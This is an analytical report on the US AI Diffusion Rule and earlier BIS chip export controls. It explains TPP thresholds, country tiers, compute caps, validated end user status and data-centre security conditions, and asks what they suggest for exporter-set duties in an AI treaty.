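# The US AI Diffusion Rule's Country Tiers and What They Suggest About Exporter-Set Duties in an AI Treaty

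## How US chip export controls reached third countries before 2025

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, was a US regulation on exports of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three groups with different access to chips. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also brought in new controls.

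Much of what the Diffusion Rule required of other countries was a supplier-imposed duty, meaning a condition that an exporting state sets alone and that others must meet to obtain the goods. These duties interest people designing an AI treaty because the few states that control the supply of advanced chips can make others accept terms without negotiating. A treaty could use the same leverage to make access to chips conditional on safety or security commitments, with less need to win over each government first.

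Between 2022 and 2024, BIS created most of the export controls that the AI Diffusion Rule later used, applying them first to China alone and then to a growing number of other countries.

### A supply chain with few sellers

Governments have trouble restricting most of what goes into an AI system, because data, algorithms and trained models can be sent as files. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern. It is detectable because training a large model requires a physical site that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable because a government can keep advanced chips from a buyer. It is quantifiable because the number of operations a chip performs gives a rough measure of what its owner can do with it.

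Excludability depends on the small number of companies that make the chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips AI developers want. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all of them, and it cannot print the finest circuits without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. US firms supply design software and other factory equipment that every leading fabricator uses. A government with authority over a few of these companies can therefore affect buyers everywhere, though Ansari thinks the period in which this holds is getting shorter.

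The controls also depend on abilities that nobody fully has yet. Ansari mentions checking who uses a chip after its sale, spotting its diversion through another country, and stopping a barred customer from renting the same computing power through the cloud or assembling it from weaker chips. (Diversion means passing exported chips, or access to them, to users the exporter has barred.) Most of what BIS did after 2022 was an attempt to close one of these gaps.

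### What a licence decides

A US export licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, in which data-centre AI chips are entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them are entry 4A090. It also sorts countries into lettered groups, and an item may need a licence for some groups only. Country Group D:5, for example, lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS's Entity List names organisations that sellers may not supply with specified goods without a licence. Under the end-use test, a computer part that normally needs no licence may need one if the seller knows it will go into a Chinese supercomputer.

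The requirement follows the goods after the first sale. A distributor who ships servers from Texas to Dubai exports them. If the buyer then sends them to Kazakhstan, that is a re-export, while selling them to another company in Dubai is an in-country transfer. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to regulate all three for any item under US jurisdiction, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

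When a seller does need a licence, the outcome depends largely on the review policy that BIS has announced. Officials grant an application under a presumption of approval unless they find a reason against it, and refuse one under a presumption of denial unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review lies somewhere between. BIS also writes licence exceptions, which let sellers export without applying for any transaction that meets set conditions.

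Chips usually reach the buyer whether the export needs no licence or needs one under a presumption of approval. But when a licence is needed, the buyer has to wait for a US official to decide on each order, and BIS can change the presumption without asking the buyer's government.

### Measuring a chip

To control chips by their power, BIS needs a number. Since October 2023 that number has been total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

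TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and neural network arithmetic consists largely of these operations. The formula multiplies by 2 because industry datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Including it stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by quoting a different precision. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip works at several precisions, the highest result counts.

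Nvidia's H100, the standard AI training chip of 2023, runs at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,824

An H100 equivalent is therefore 15,824 TPP, and dividing a larger total by that number gives the equivalent number of chips. The White House used much the same rate in January 2025, when it equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, a figure given in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). TPP is a theoretical peak rate that leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two shipments with equal TPP can be suited to different uses.

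The main threshold in entry 3A090 is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. Buyers could get around a per-chip threshold by combining smaller chips, since three chips of 1,600 add up to 4,800. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density reaches 5.92. The H100, at about 814 square millimetres, has a density of around 19.

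### Chips made in Taiwan

BIS can control the sale of an H100 from a Taiwanese factory to a buyer in Shenzhen even if the chip never enters the United States. It does so under the foreign direct product rule, through which the US claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The rule can cover a chip that is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or one made in a plant that is itself such a product or whose major equipment is. Because leading chip factories all use American tools, nearly every advanced chip meets one of these conditions. If the chip is also on the control list and is bound for a covered destination or company, the foreign manufacturer needs a US licence to ship it.

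The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created two new rules of this type, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers, and widened a third that covered 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. BIS also addressed chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Under certain conditions, the designer needs a US licence to send its own design out of China for production, and a foreign factory that makes a chip from an unlicensed design also breaks US rules.

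Fabricators may not know what a customer's chip can do, so in 2023 BIS gave them a warning sign to look for. If a product for a covered customer contains more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fabricator should presume that it probably needs a licence, unless it can establish otherwise. (An H100 has 80 billion transistors.) BIS also offered a model certificate that companies can pass up or down the supply chain to tell each other whether the rule applies.

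The worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing has outlasted the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 regulation kept it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### From China to third countries

The October 2022 chip controls targeted one country, China. Sellers needed a licence to send 3A090 chips there, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. BIS cited China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. It added that China's policy of merging military and civilian industry made it hard to tell which goods would end up in forbidden uses, which is an argument for controlling exports to the whole country rather than to listed customers.

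BIS imposed the control unilaterally and said it would replace it with a multilateral one if an international export control regime adopted one. It consulted its technical advisory committees beforehand but asked for public comments only when it issued the rule. When a commenter later asked for more time before such rules take effect, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

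Within months, in January 2023, BIS first extended the controls to Macau, a Special Administrative Region of China, because of the risk that goods would pass from there to the mainland.

By October 2023, BIS's concern had widened. It wanted to block diversion through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI. It had also seen credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and were using and running data centres outside China that contained these chips.

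BIS addressed the first problem by extending the licence requirement beyond Country Group D:5 to D:1 (national security concerns) and D:4 (missile technology proliferation concerns). It excluded countries that were also in A:5 or A:6, two lists of closer partners. The newly covered countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS addressed the second problem by applying the controls to companies anywhere in the world if they or their ultimate parent had headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, provided the seller knew of the connection.

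The effect on a buyer of the most powerful data-centre chips, one not on the Entity List, was this:

| Buyer | After October 2022 | After October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Company in mainland China | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Emirati company in the Emirates | No licence | Licence, presumption of approval |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in the Emirates | No licence | Licence, presumption of denial |
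| Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | No licence | Licence |
| German company in Germany | No licence | No licence |

The second row matters most for what came later. BIS had no complaint against the Emirati company and expected to approve the sale, but the company still needed permission because of what someone else might do with the chips.

BIS softened the change in places. It created a licence exception for somewhat weaker chips. Sellers using the exception had to notify BIS of sales to China and wait 25 days for a possible objection, but they did not have to give notice of sales to D:1 and D:4 countries outside the arms-embargo list. BIS also issued a temporary general licence that let companies without headquarters or a parent in the listed countries keep assembling and testing chips there for customers elsewhere.

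Many of the companies that had commented on the 2022 controls warned that this kind of expansion would give firms that re-export more reason to design American content out of their products as their burden grew. BIS shared the concern about unilateral controls that put US companies at a disadvantage. It responded by clarifying the controls and, where it could, narrowing the range of goods they covered, even as it added countries. The companies' warning applies directly to supplier-imposed duties, because a supplier can set terms only while buyers have no alternative.

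A Chinese company that could not buy chips for a data centre abroad might still rent time on someone else's chips. BIS's only response to this in 2023 was to ask cloud providers for their views on possible rules, including a duty to check who their customers were.

The licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 is in force again. Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 regulation as restoring it.

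### Approval in advance for data centres

After October 2023, an operator in the Gulf or Central Asia that wanted to build a large data centre faced at least one licence application for its chips, and possibly many. On 2 October 2024, BIS opened a version of its validated end user programme, previously run for India and China, to data centres in any country where the advanced chips needed a licence, except those in Country Group D:5 (Federal Register, 2024). The programme lets BIS approve a buyer in advance so that sellers can ship to it without a licence each time.

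Besides describing the building, an operator's application had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it, and disclose its dealings with organisations on US blacklists. The operator had to describe its physical security and its cybersecurity plan, including compliance with the relevant US technical standards. It also had to explain how much computing power each intended use required and how it would keep prohibited vendors out of its supply chain. A committee with members from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then decided whether to approve the application.

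Approval came as a letter with conditions, which the committee set according to the risks of each case. In the Federal Register's examples, an operator might have to bar people working for organisations of concern, or keep the computing power it supplied to certain countries below a ceiling. Operators had to accept on-site reviews by US officials and report to BIS twice a year. They could not pass the chips to another company in the same country, and could move them only between their own approved sites.

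All of these were promises by a company, but the committee would also consider whether the host country had given the US government assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. An interested operator's national government would "need to engage the Commerce and State Departments" to provide them, so a private firm's fast route to chips had come to depend partly on its government's diplomacy. Such government-to-government assurances, which a recipient state gives the exporting state in return for access, could extend to matters well outside the data centre, such as the country's own export controls and its adherence to multilateral export control regimes.

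The programme was optional, and operators who disliked its terms could apply for ordinary licences instead. It mattered only where buyers needed a licence. At the end of 2024, a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil could generally buy H100s without one, as long as it was not on the Entity List and had no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

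## The January 2025 rule: three groups of countries and their compute limits

The Diffusion Rule would have ended that freedom for both countries. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them, to any buyer in any country, and also to re-export them or transfer them within a country. To cover chips made in foreign factories, BIS replaced the list of country groups in the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing with the word "worldwide". An H100 shipped to Brazil from Taiwan would have needed the same permission as one shipped from Texas.

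BIS then eased much of the restriction through licence exceptions and review policies that depended on the buyer's country. Commentators soon called the resulting country groups "tiers". The table shows how BIS treated a buyer whose location, headquarters and ultimate parent company were all in the same tier.

| | First tier | Middle tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 18 partners of the United States | About 150 countries | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau |
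| Orders up to 26.9 million TPP a year | No licence | No licence, but paperwork for BIS | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Larger orders | No licence, if the buyer signs a certificate | Licence, presumption of approval until the country reaches its limit, then a policy of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |

A buyer's treatment depended on both its own location and where its parent company was headquartered. For example, a Berlin subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the first-tier exception, and a Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese company faced a presumption of denial, as it had since 2023.

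BIS also controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Exporters needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more, and BIS would, by default, refuse licences for users based outside the first tier. BIS exempted models whose developers had published the weights, and any closed model less capable than the best published one.

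### Who was in each tier

BIS put 18 partners in the first tier. From the EU it chose Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, and from the rest of Europe Norway and the United Kingdom. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. (The official list has 19 entries because it includes the United States.)

Ten of the EU's 27 members are on the list. So are 13 of NATO's 32, counting the United States. BIS left out the rest:

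| Membership | Countries outside the first tier |
|---|---|
| EU and NATO (14) | Bulgaria, Croatia, Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |
| EU only (3) | Austria, Cyprus, Malta |
| NATO only (5) | Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Turkey |

The tiers did not match US alliances. Ireland, which is not in NATO, was in the first tier, while Poland and the Baltic states were not, despite what Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, calls their vigorous support for US security initiatives. The tiers also divided the EU's single market, as Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) point out in *Silent Saboteurs*.

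For the third tier, BIS used an existing list, Country Group D:5, and added Macau. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti, Cambodia, the Central African Republic and Zimbabwe. Harithas also includes Burma, which brings the total to 23. The group includes countries with little or no AI industry because BIS bases it on the State Department's arms embargoes, according to a note in the copy on the customs reference site CustomsMobile. Governments had imposed those embargoes over wars, coups and repression, and BIS kept its existing strict policy for all of these countries.

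All other countries were in the middle tier. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 18 were in the first tier (the United States and all its listed partners except Taiwan, which is not a UN member) and 23 were in the third, which leaves 152. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* says about 120, which is too low for the lists that BIS used. The middle-tier countries, which included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen, had nothing in common except that they were in neither of the other tiers.

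### How BIS chose its partners

BIS published two criteria for the first tier. A country's government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. When BIS justified the same list of countries for model weights a few pages later, its second criterion was instead that the ecosystem encourage uses of AI with significant economic benefits. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used the first version, describing countries with robust protection of technology and ecosystems aligned with US interests.

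BIS did not publish how it measured either criterion, what score a country needed, how any country scored, or why it left any particular country out. Outsiders can test the first criterion to a limited extent, because BIS records which countries belong to the multilateral export control regimes. In BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Greece have the same entries as Belgium, Denmark and Germany, but only the last three were in the first tier. All seven belong to the four main regimes, which cover conventional arms and dual-use goods, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear supplies, and all seven are in A:5, one of BIS's lists of closer partners. Taiwan was in the first tier even though it appears in Group D, where BIS lists countries that raise particular concerns. BIS was therefore looking at more than formal membership when it assessed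 measures to prevent diversion.

Harithas infers that the United States applied an unofficial "secondary filter" because it wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement mirrored its own. Under this filter, even a dependable ally could fail if it lacked institutional capacity or if US officials saw it as a diversion risk. Harithas also sorts the first tier into intelligence partners, close Western allies and countries important to chipmaking, which would explain Taiwan's inclusion. This account is plausible, but Harithas reconstructed it from the list of countries. Without BIS's assessments, nobody can tell whether Portugal failed on enforcement, on its ecosystem or on something else.

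Goujon and colleagues note that the rule contained no route from the middle tier to the first. BIS promised to review the size of the limits every year with the State, Energy and Defense departments, but made no such promise about which countries were on the list. A government that wanted to move up had two general sentences to work from and no procedure for applying.

### What the first tier had to sign

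The White House described sales to the 18 partners as free of restrictions, which was nearly true. A buyer based in the first tier could receive any quantity of chips without a licence once it had signed a one-time certificate. The buyer promised not to pass the chips to prohibited users or uses. It also promised that, without BIS's permission, it would not transfer them to any company located or based outside the first tier, or rent a company from outside the tier enough computing power to train a model above the 10^26 threshold.

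The seller had to send BIS the certificate if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP or more (about 16,000 H100s). Below that, the seller kept it on file.

These terms made first-tier companies responsible for part of the enforcement. A Dutch cloud provider that had bought its chips freely would still have to check whether a large customer came from a middle-tier country, such as Poland or India, before letting it train a very large model. Large first-tier operators that wanted to put data centres in middle-tier countries faced separate limits.

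### The country allocation

For larger orders from the middle tier, BIS set a compute cap, which it called a country allocation. It was the same for every country:

790,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,824 TPP per H100 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Malta, with about half a million people, had the same allocation as India, with 1.4 billion. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes this uniform allocation in *The Parting Blow*. Harithas estimates that the allocation, roughly 50,000 H100s, would cost about $1.25 billion.

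The allocation covered 2025 through 2027 as a whole, so a country that used it up in 2025 got no more in 2026. The limit applied to what a country had installed, so chips that broke, or that the owner resold or moved elsewhere, stopped counting. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count.

Several other kinds of chip did not count toward a country's cap either. BIS excluded small orders, and it gave the operators it approved in advance larger limits of their own. It let private companies import chips without a licence to develop, manufacture or store them, so a Malaysian plant assembling servers for customers elsewhere would not use up Malaysia's allocation. The cap also excluded less powerful chips, and Goujon and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H20, which fell below the threshold for the worldwide licence requirement.

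The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept a running total of the TPP licensed to each country and promised to publish it. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set up a table of these totals and each country's allocation. Each licence application had to include a purchase order for the actual quantity, and licences generally lasted one year. These conditions made it harder for a company to reserve part of the allocation for chips it might never buy. They also meant that the allocation went to whoever applied first. The licensing policy gave the host government no say in whether a university, a bank or a foreign cloud company used up its country's share.

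The rule was unclear about when BIS would start counting chips toward the limits. Under the explanatory part, BIS would count exports from 13 January 2025, but under the operative text it would count chips it had licensed. A Polish company did not need a licence until the compliance date in May, so its purchases in the four months before then would have counted under the first passage but not the second.

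Once a country had reached its allocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would review further applications under a "policy of denial". This was firmer than the presumption of denial that applied to China, because an applicant can try to overcome a presumption. ArentFox Schiff describes both as presumptions, but BIS used the two phrases separately. On paper, a Swiss company applying after Switzerland had used up its allocation was therefore in a slightly worse position than a Chinese company, though in practice both should have expected a refusal.

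BIS set no figures for the years after 2027. It said it would decide later, citing changing security needs, geopolitics and the pace of the industry.

### Small orders

Under a licence exception, a middle-tier buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year. The limit applied to each buyer across all its suppliers. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so that a corporate group could not multiply its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. Sellers could not use the exception for sales through distributors. They had to get a signed statement that the buyer was still within its limit and send BIS a copy within 30 days of the export. For shipments of about 3.2 million TPP, some 200 H100s, they had to tell BIS beforehand. A buyer that reached the annual limit had to report this itself.

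BIS did not limit the number of buyers in a country. Ten companies that each bought the full amount for three years would together bring in 51,000 H100s, more than the country allocation. The exception therefore did not cap a country's total, but it made it hard for any one owner to build a large cluster. This fits BIS's stated purpose of allowing quantities well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

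The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations, and called the arrangement an improvement over the status quo. It was an improvement for a Saudi university, whose supplier had needed a licence for even a small order of H100s since October 2023. But a Brazilian university, which had needed neither a licence nor a certificate, would now need the certificate.

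The drafting left some doubt about whether the small-order exception applied even to Saudi Arabia. A separate provision lists the only licence exceptions that sellers may use for these chips in the D:1 and D:4 countries, which include Saudi Arabia, and BIS did not add the small-order exception to that list. The omission looks like an oversight, because the exception's own terms rule out only Macau, the arms-embargoed countries and companies based in those places.

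### A 100,000-chip site in Brazil

Suppose that a Brazilian company without any special approval planned a data centre with 100,000 H100s. The computing power it needed would be:

100,000 × 15,824 = 1,582,400,000 TPP

Brazil's entire allocation would cover just under half of that. The company could also place small orders of 26.9 million TPP in each of the three years, because these did not count against the cap. The table shows the result, along with the equivalent numbers of two newer Nvidia products, the B200 and the GB300. The conversions use Harithas's figures of 21,987 B200s or 13,192 GB300s for the country allocation.

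| | TPP (millions) | H100s | B200s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned site | 1,582.4 | 100,000 | 44,000 | 26,400 |
| Brazil's allocation, 2025–2027 | 790.0 | 49,900 | 22,000 | 13,200 |
| Small orders over three years | 80.7 | 5,100 | 2,200 | 1,300 |
| Shortfall at the end of 2027 | 711.7 | 45,000 | 19,800 | 11,900 |

At best, the site would end 2027 with about 55,000 H100s, assuming no other Brazilian buyer obtained a licence first. Once BIS had licensed the full allocation to this company, it would refuse any other ordinary Brazilian buyer that wanted more than 1,700 H100s in a year.

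The company could get round this by applying to become a validated end user, with a larger limit of its own. Alternatively, Brazil's government could give the United States assurances and have the national cap doubled to about 99,850 H100s. Nearly the whole site would then have fitted, though again with no room left for other buyers. The list of countries with such assurances was still empty in the 25 February version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

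Switching to newer chips would not have given Brazil more computing power, because the rule capped its total at 790 million TPP. That cap allowed about 50,000 H100s or 13,192 GB300s, which do the same work by the TPP measure, though the GB300s would probably take up less space. Harithas presents the falling number of chips as a cap that shrinks in practice, reaching half of 13,192 by 2027 if chip performance keeps doubling every 1.9 years. The computing power allowed would stay the same, but Brazil would fall behind countries without a cap, where developers would be buying more and better chips each year.

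The small-order exception would lose value in the same way. Its 26.9 million TPP would buy 1,700 H100s or about 450 GB300s.

### Why BIS wanted limits everywhere

BIS justified a worldwide licence requirement mainly by arguing that any export of advanced AI, or of the means to build it, adds some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is trustworthy and is in an allied country with good export controls. It again cited Chinese companies' purchases through foreign subsidiaries. Sales to these subsidiaries had required licences since October 2023, but a seller who did not know who owned its customer would not apply for one. If every large sale outside the first tier needed a licence, BIS would see where the chips were going, who would use them and for what.

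This is a good argument for licences, but it explains less well why BIS also needed a cap, especially for countries like Switzerland or Portugal. Harithas interprets the cap as an admission that the United States could not police every data centre, so it tried to reduce the world's surplus of chips, some of which might reach China. BIS did not give this explanation in those words.

A second concern was that a company could use chips without possessing them, by renting computing power. In 2023 BIS had only asked for comments on this practice, but now it began to restrict it through the certificate that first-tier buyers had to sign and a new warning sign for cloud providers. A provider training a model above the threshold for the US subsidiary of a company from outside the first tier had to consider the risk that the customer would send the finished weights abroad without a licence. BIS did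 not restrict the ordinary use of finished models over the internet, and the White House said that even countries of concern could keep using chips for general purposes such as banking and telecommunications.

BIS also wanted to influence where developers trained the most advanced models. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the rule ensured that infrastructure for such training "remains in the United States and closely allied countries". BIS itself wrote that the middle tier's allocation would let users there develop any AI model short of the frontier.

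Whether the cap was small enough for that depends on when one asks. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s, running at 40% of its peak speed, would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations per second:

50,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^19

At that rate it would reach 10^26 operations, BIS's threshold for an advanced model, in about 59 days. So a middle-tier country that put its whole allocation into one site could have trained a model above the threshold. But BIS expected the threshold to stop mattering because leading developers would soon be building much larger clusters. It set the limits for approved operators to stay about a year behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced training would require, and those limits rose eightfold, from 633 million TPP per company and country in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The ordinary country allocation would have equaled the approved-operator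 limit in the spring of 2025 but been less than a sixth of it by 2027. The fixed country cap would have kept frontier training out of the middle tier mainly because the clusters needed for that training were expected to outgrow it.

BIS saw a safety benefit in this delay. If the largest clusters and the newest weights spread in stages, governments and developers would have time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections before the next one reached the rest of the world. This reasoning would apply even to a well-run data centre in Lisbon, so it has little to do with China. It is also the BIS argument closest to what a safety treaty might aim at.

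BIS also used the cap as an incentive. It wrote that the allocations would encourage companies to meet the conditions for validated status, which would let them buy far more. Companies would have had little reason to seek that status if the cap had been generous.

BIS also had to consider the drawbacks of restricting sales. It acknowledged that the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless trusted users abroad could buy large quantities of chips, and that American developers might need big clusters overseas to stay ahead. Under the law that authorises export controls, BIS must also preserve US technological leadership. It included the exceptions and the presumption of approval to address these concerns. The White House's stated aim was for the world's AI to run "on American rails", which requires other countries to buy American chips as well as accept limits on them.

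### The timetable

BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025 and made it effective the same day. Some of the new exceptions were available immediately, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Goods already on their way to a port or a buyer on that date could still arrive under the old rules until 16 June. Some of the security requirements for storing model weights would not apply until 15 January 2026.

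This was an interim final rule, so BIS issued it first and invited comments afterwards. The White House said the administration had spent ten months in discussions with companies, members of Congress and foreign partners, but governments in the middle tier saw the final limits only when everyone else did. Comments were due by 15 May, the day compliance was due to begin, so BIS would have started enforcing the caps before it could answer comments that arrived that day. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS told its enforcement officials on 13 May not to apply the rule, so no exporter ever had to comply with the new requirements.

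## What data centres and governments had to promise in return for more chips

An operator that wanted more chips than its country's cap allowed could apply to become a validated end user. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security split this status into two kinds, universal and national. In return for the extra chips, the operator accepted a long list of security conditions, and in many cases its government also had to reach an agreement with Washington.

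### Universal and national users

Universal status was open to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of its 18 first-tier partners. A single approval let a company build data centres in any country outside the third tier. BIS aimed to decide on complete applications within 30 days and promised not to attach requirements to approvals beyond those on its published list. An approved company had to notify BIS 180 days before chips first went to a new data centre and 60 days before it moved chips between countries. BIS kept the right to require licences for such moves, or to set extra conditions for entering a new country. The White House called the status "global and enduring", which overstates how much a company could rely on it.

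Companies from anywhere outside the third tier could apply for national status, though it mostly helped those in the middle tier. Each approval covered one country. BIS set itself no deadline for deciding on applications, and it could add requirements based on the location's risks.

BIS also limited how many chips a national user could have installed. The ceiling began at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, reached 100,000 at the end of that year and ended at 320,000 in 2027:

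5,064,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,824 TPP per H100 ≈ 320,000 H100s

This limit applied to each company in each country, so two national users in Brazil could together have held 640,000 H100s by 2027, about 13 times Brazil's ordinary cap. The Brazilian company that wanted a site with 100,000 H100s could have finished it in the last quarter of 2025, when the ceiling reached 1,582.5 million TPP, just above the 1,582.4 million the site needed.

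In many data centres, one company owns the building, another owns the chips and a third runs them or guards the site. The owner of the chips had to apply for authorisation, and if a different company ran them, it needed its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its published answers that it might ask the other companies for written assurances about anything the owner could not vouch for.

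### Where a universal user could put its chips

Universal users had no fixed ceiling. BIS limited the shares of their computing power that they could place in different countries, and summarised the limits in its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The shares applied to the total TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. For a firm with one million H100 equivalents, they worked out as follows:

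| Location | US firm | Japanese firm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 500,000 (50%) | No minimum |
| United States and first-tier partners together | At least 750,000 (75%) | At least 750,000 (75%) |
| All middle-tier countries together | At most 250,000 (25%) | At most 250,000 (25%) |
| Any one middle-tier country | At most 70,000 (7%) | At most 70,000 (7%) |

A US firm that used every allowance would have 500,000 H100s at home, 250,000 in partner countries and 250,000 in the middle tier. It would have to spread the middle-tier chips across at least four countries, because three could hold only 210,000.

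The limits grew with the company. To put 100,000 H100s in Brazil, a universal user needed a worldwide total of about 1.43 million:

100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,430,000

Once a company had 7% of its chips in one country, it could add 7,000 more there only by adding 93,000 elsewhere. The White House wrote that the 7% share would probably amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. A company would need nearly three million chips in total to have that many in a single country.

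A Japanese firm with one million H100s and plans for one very large site in India might therefore have preferred national status. From the third quarter of 2025, the national ceiling was 80,000, above the 70,000 that universal status would have allowed. But the firm could not have combined the two statuses to get round the 7% limit, because a universal user had to count all its chips, however it had obtained them.

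### The security conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the conditions for both kinds of user in the 19 paragraphs of supplement no. 10 to part 748 of its regulations. The conditions remained in the Code of Federal Regulations long after BIS stopped enforcing the rule, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still had the text in late August 2026.

Operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, which covered site security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff. Operators approved early could have received chips for months before they had to finish securing the building. The other conditions had no such delay.

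| Condition | What the operator had to do | When | How BIS could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site security | Meet FedRAMP High, a US standard for cloud services that handle sensitive government data; detect tampering; have no windows in the server core; keep a roving guard or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response | January 2026 | Yearly certificate from an accredited assessor |
| AI cybersecurity | Keep advanced model weights on dedicated machines, log use and limit how fast data can leave | January 2026 | Operator's records, on request |
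| Staff | Vet everyone with access; keep people who had worked for third-tier governments or blacklisted organisations from entering unescorted | January 2026 | Operator's records and site visits |
| Supply chain | End dependence on advanced chips and network equipment from third-tier companies; track chips in transit and at disposal | On approval | Application; reports of theft or loss within 30 days |
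| Ownership | Have no ties to the military organisations BIS specified; disclose joint ventures, shareholders and lenders from third-tier countries | On approval | Operator's disclosures |
| Location | Keep within the universal shares or the national ceiling | On approval | Chip counts twice a year |
| Customers and uses | Refuse barred users; do not support censorship, unlawful surveillance or other abuses of human rights | On approval | National users' customer lists twice a year |

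BIS estimated that the whole rule would require about 800 extra submissions to the government, but it did not publish an estimate of what these measures would cost an operator. The burden would have varied a great deal. Large American cloud companies already sold FedRAMP High services to US agencies, while a new operator in Kazakhstan would have had to build to the standard from scratch and hire a FedRAMP-accredited assessor that had already certified a provider at that level. The new operator could still have applied without a track record, because BIS would have accepted a credible plan.

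The rule on moving data out of the building is easier to understand with numbers. Operators had to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send data, and hold it to that rate. If the whole model could leak through a connection within six months at that rate, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow interface for a defined purpose, such as answering users' questions. For a model with one terabyte of weights, the stricter treatment would begin at about 63 kilobytes per second:

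10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

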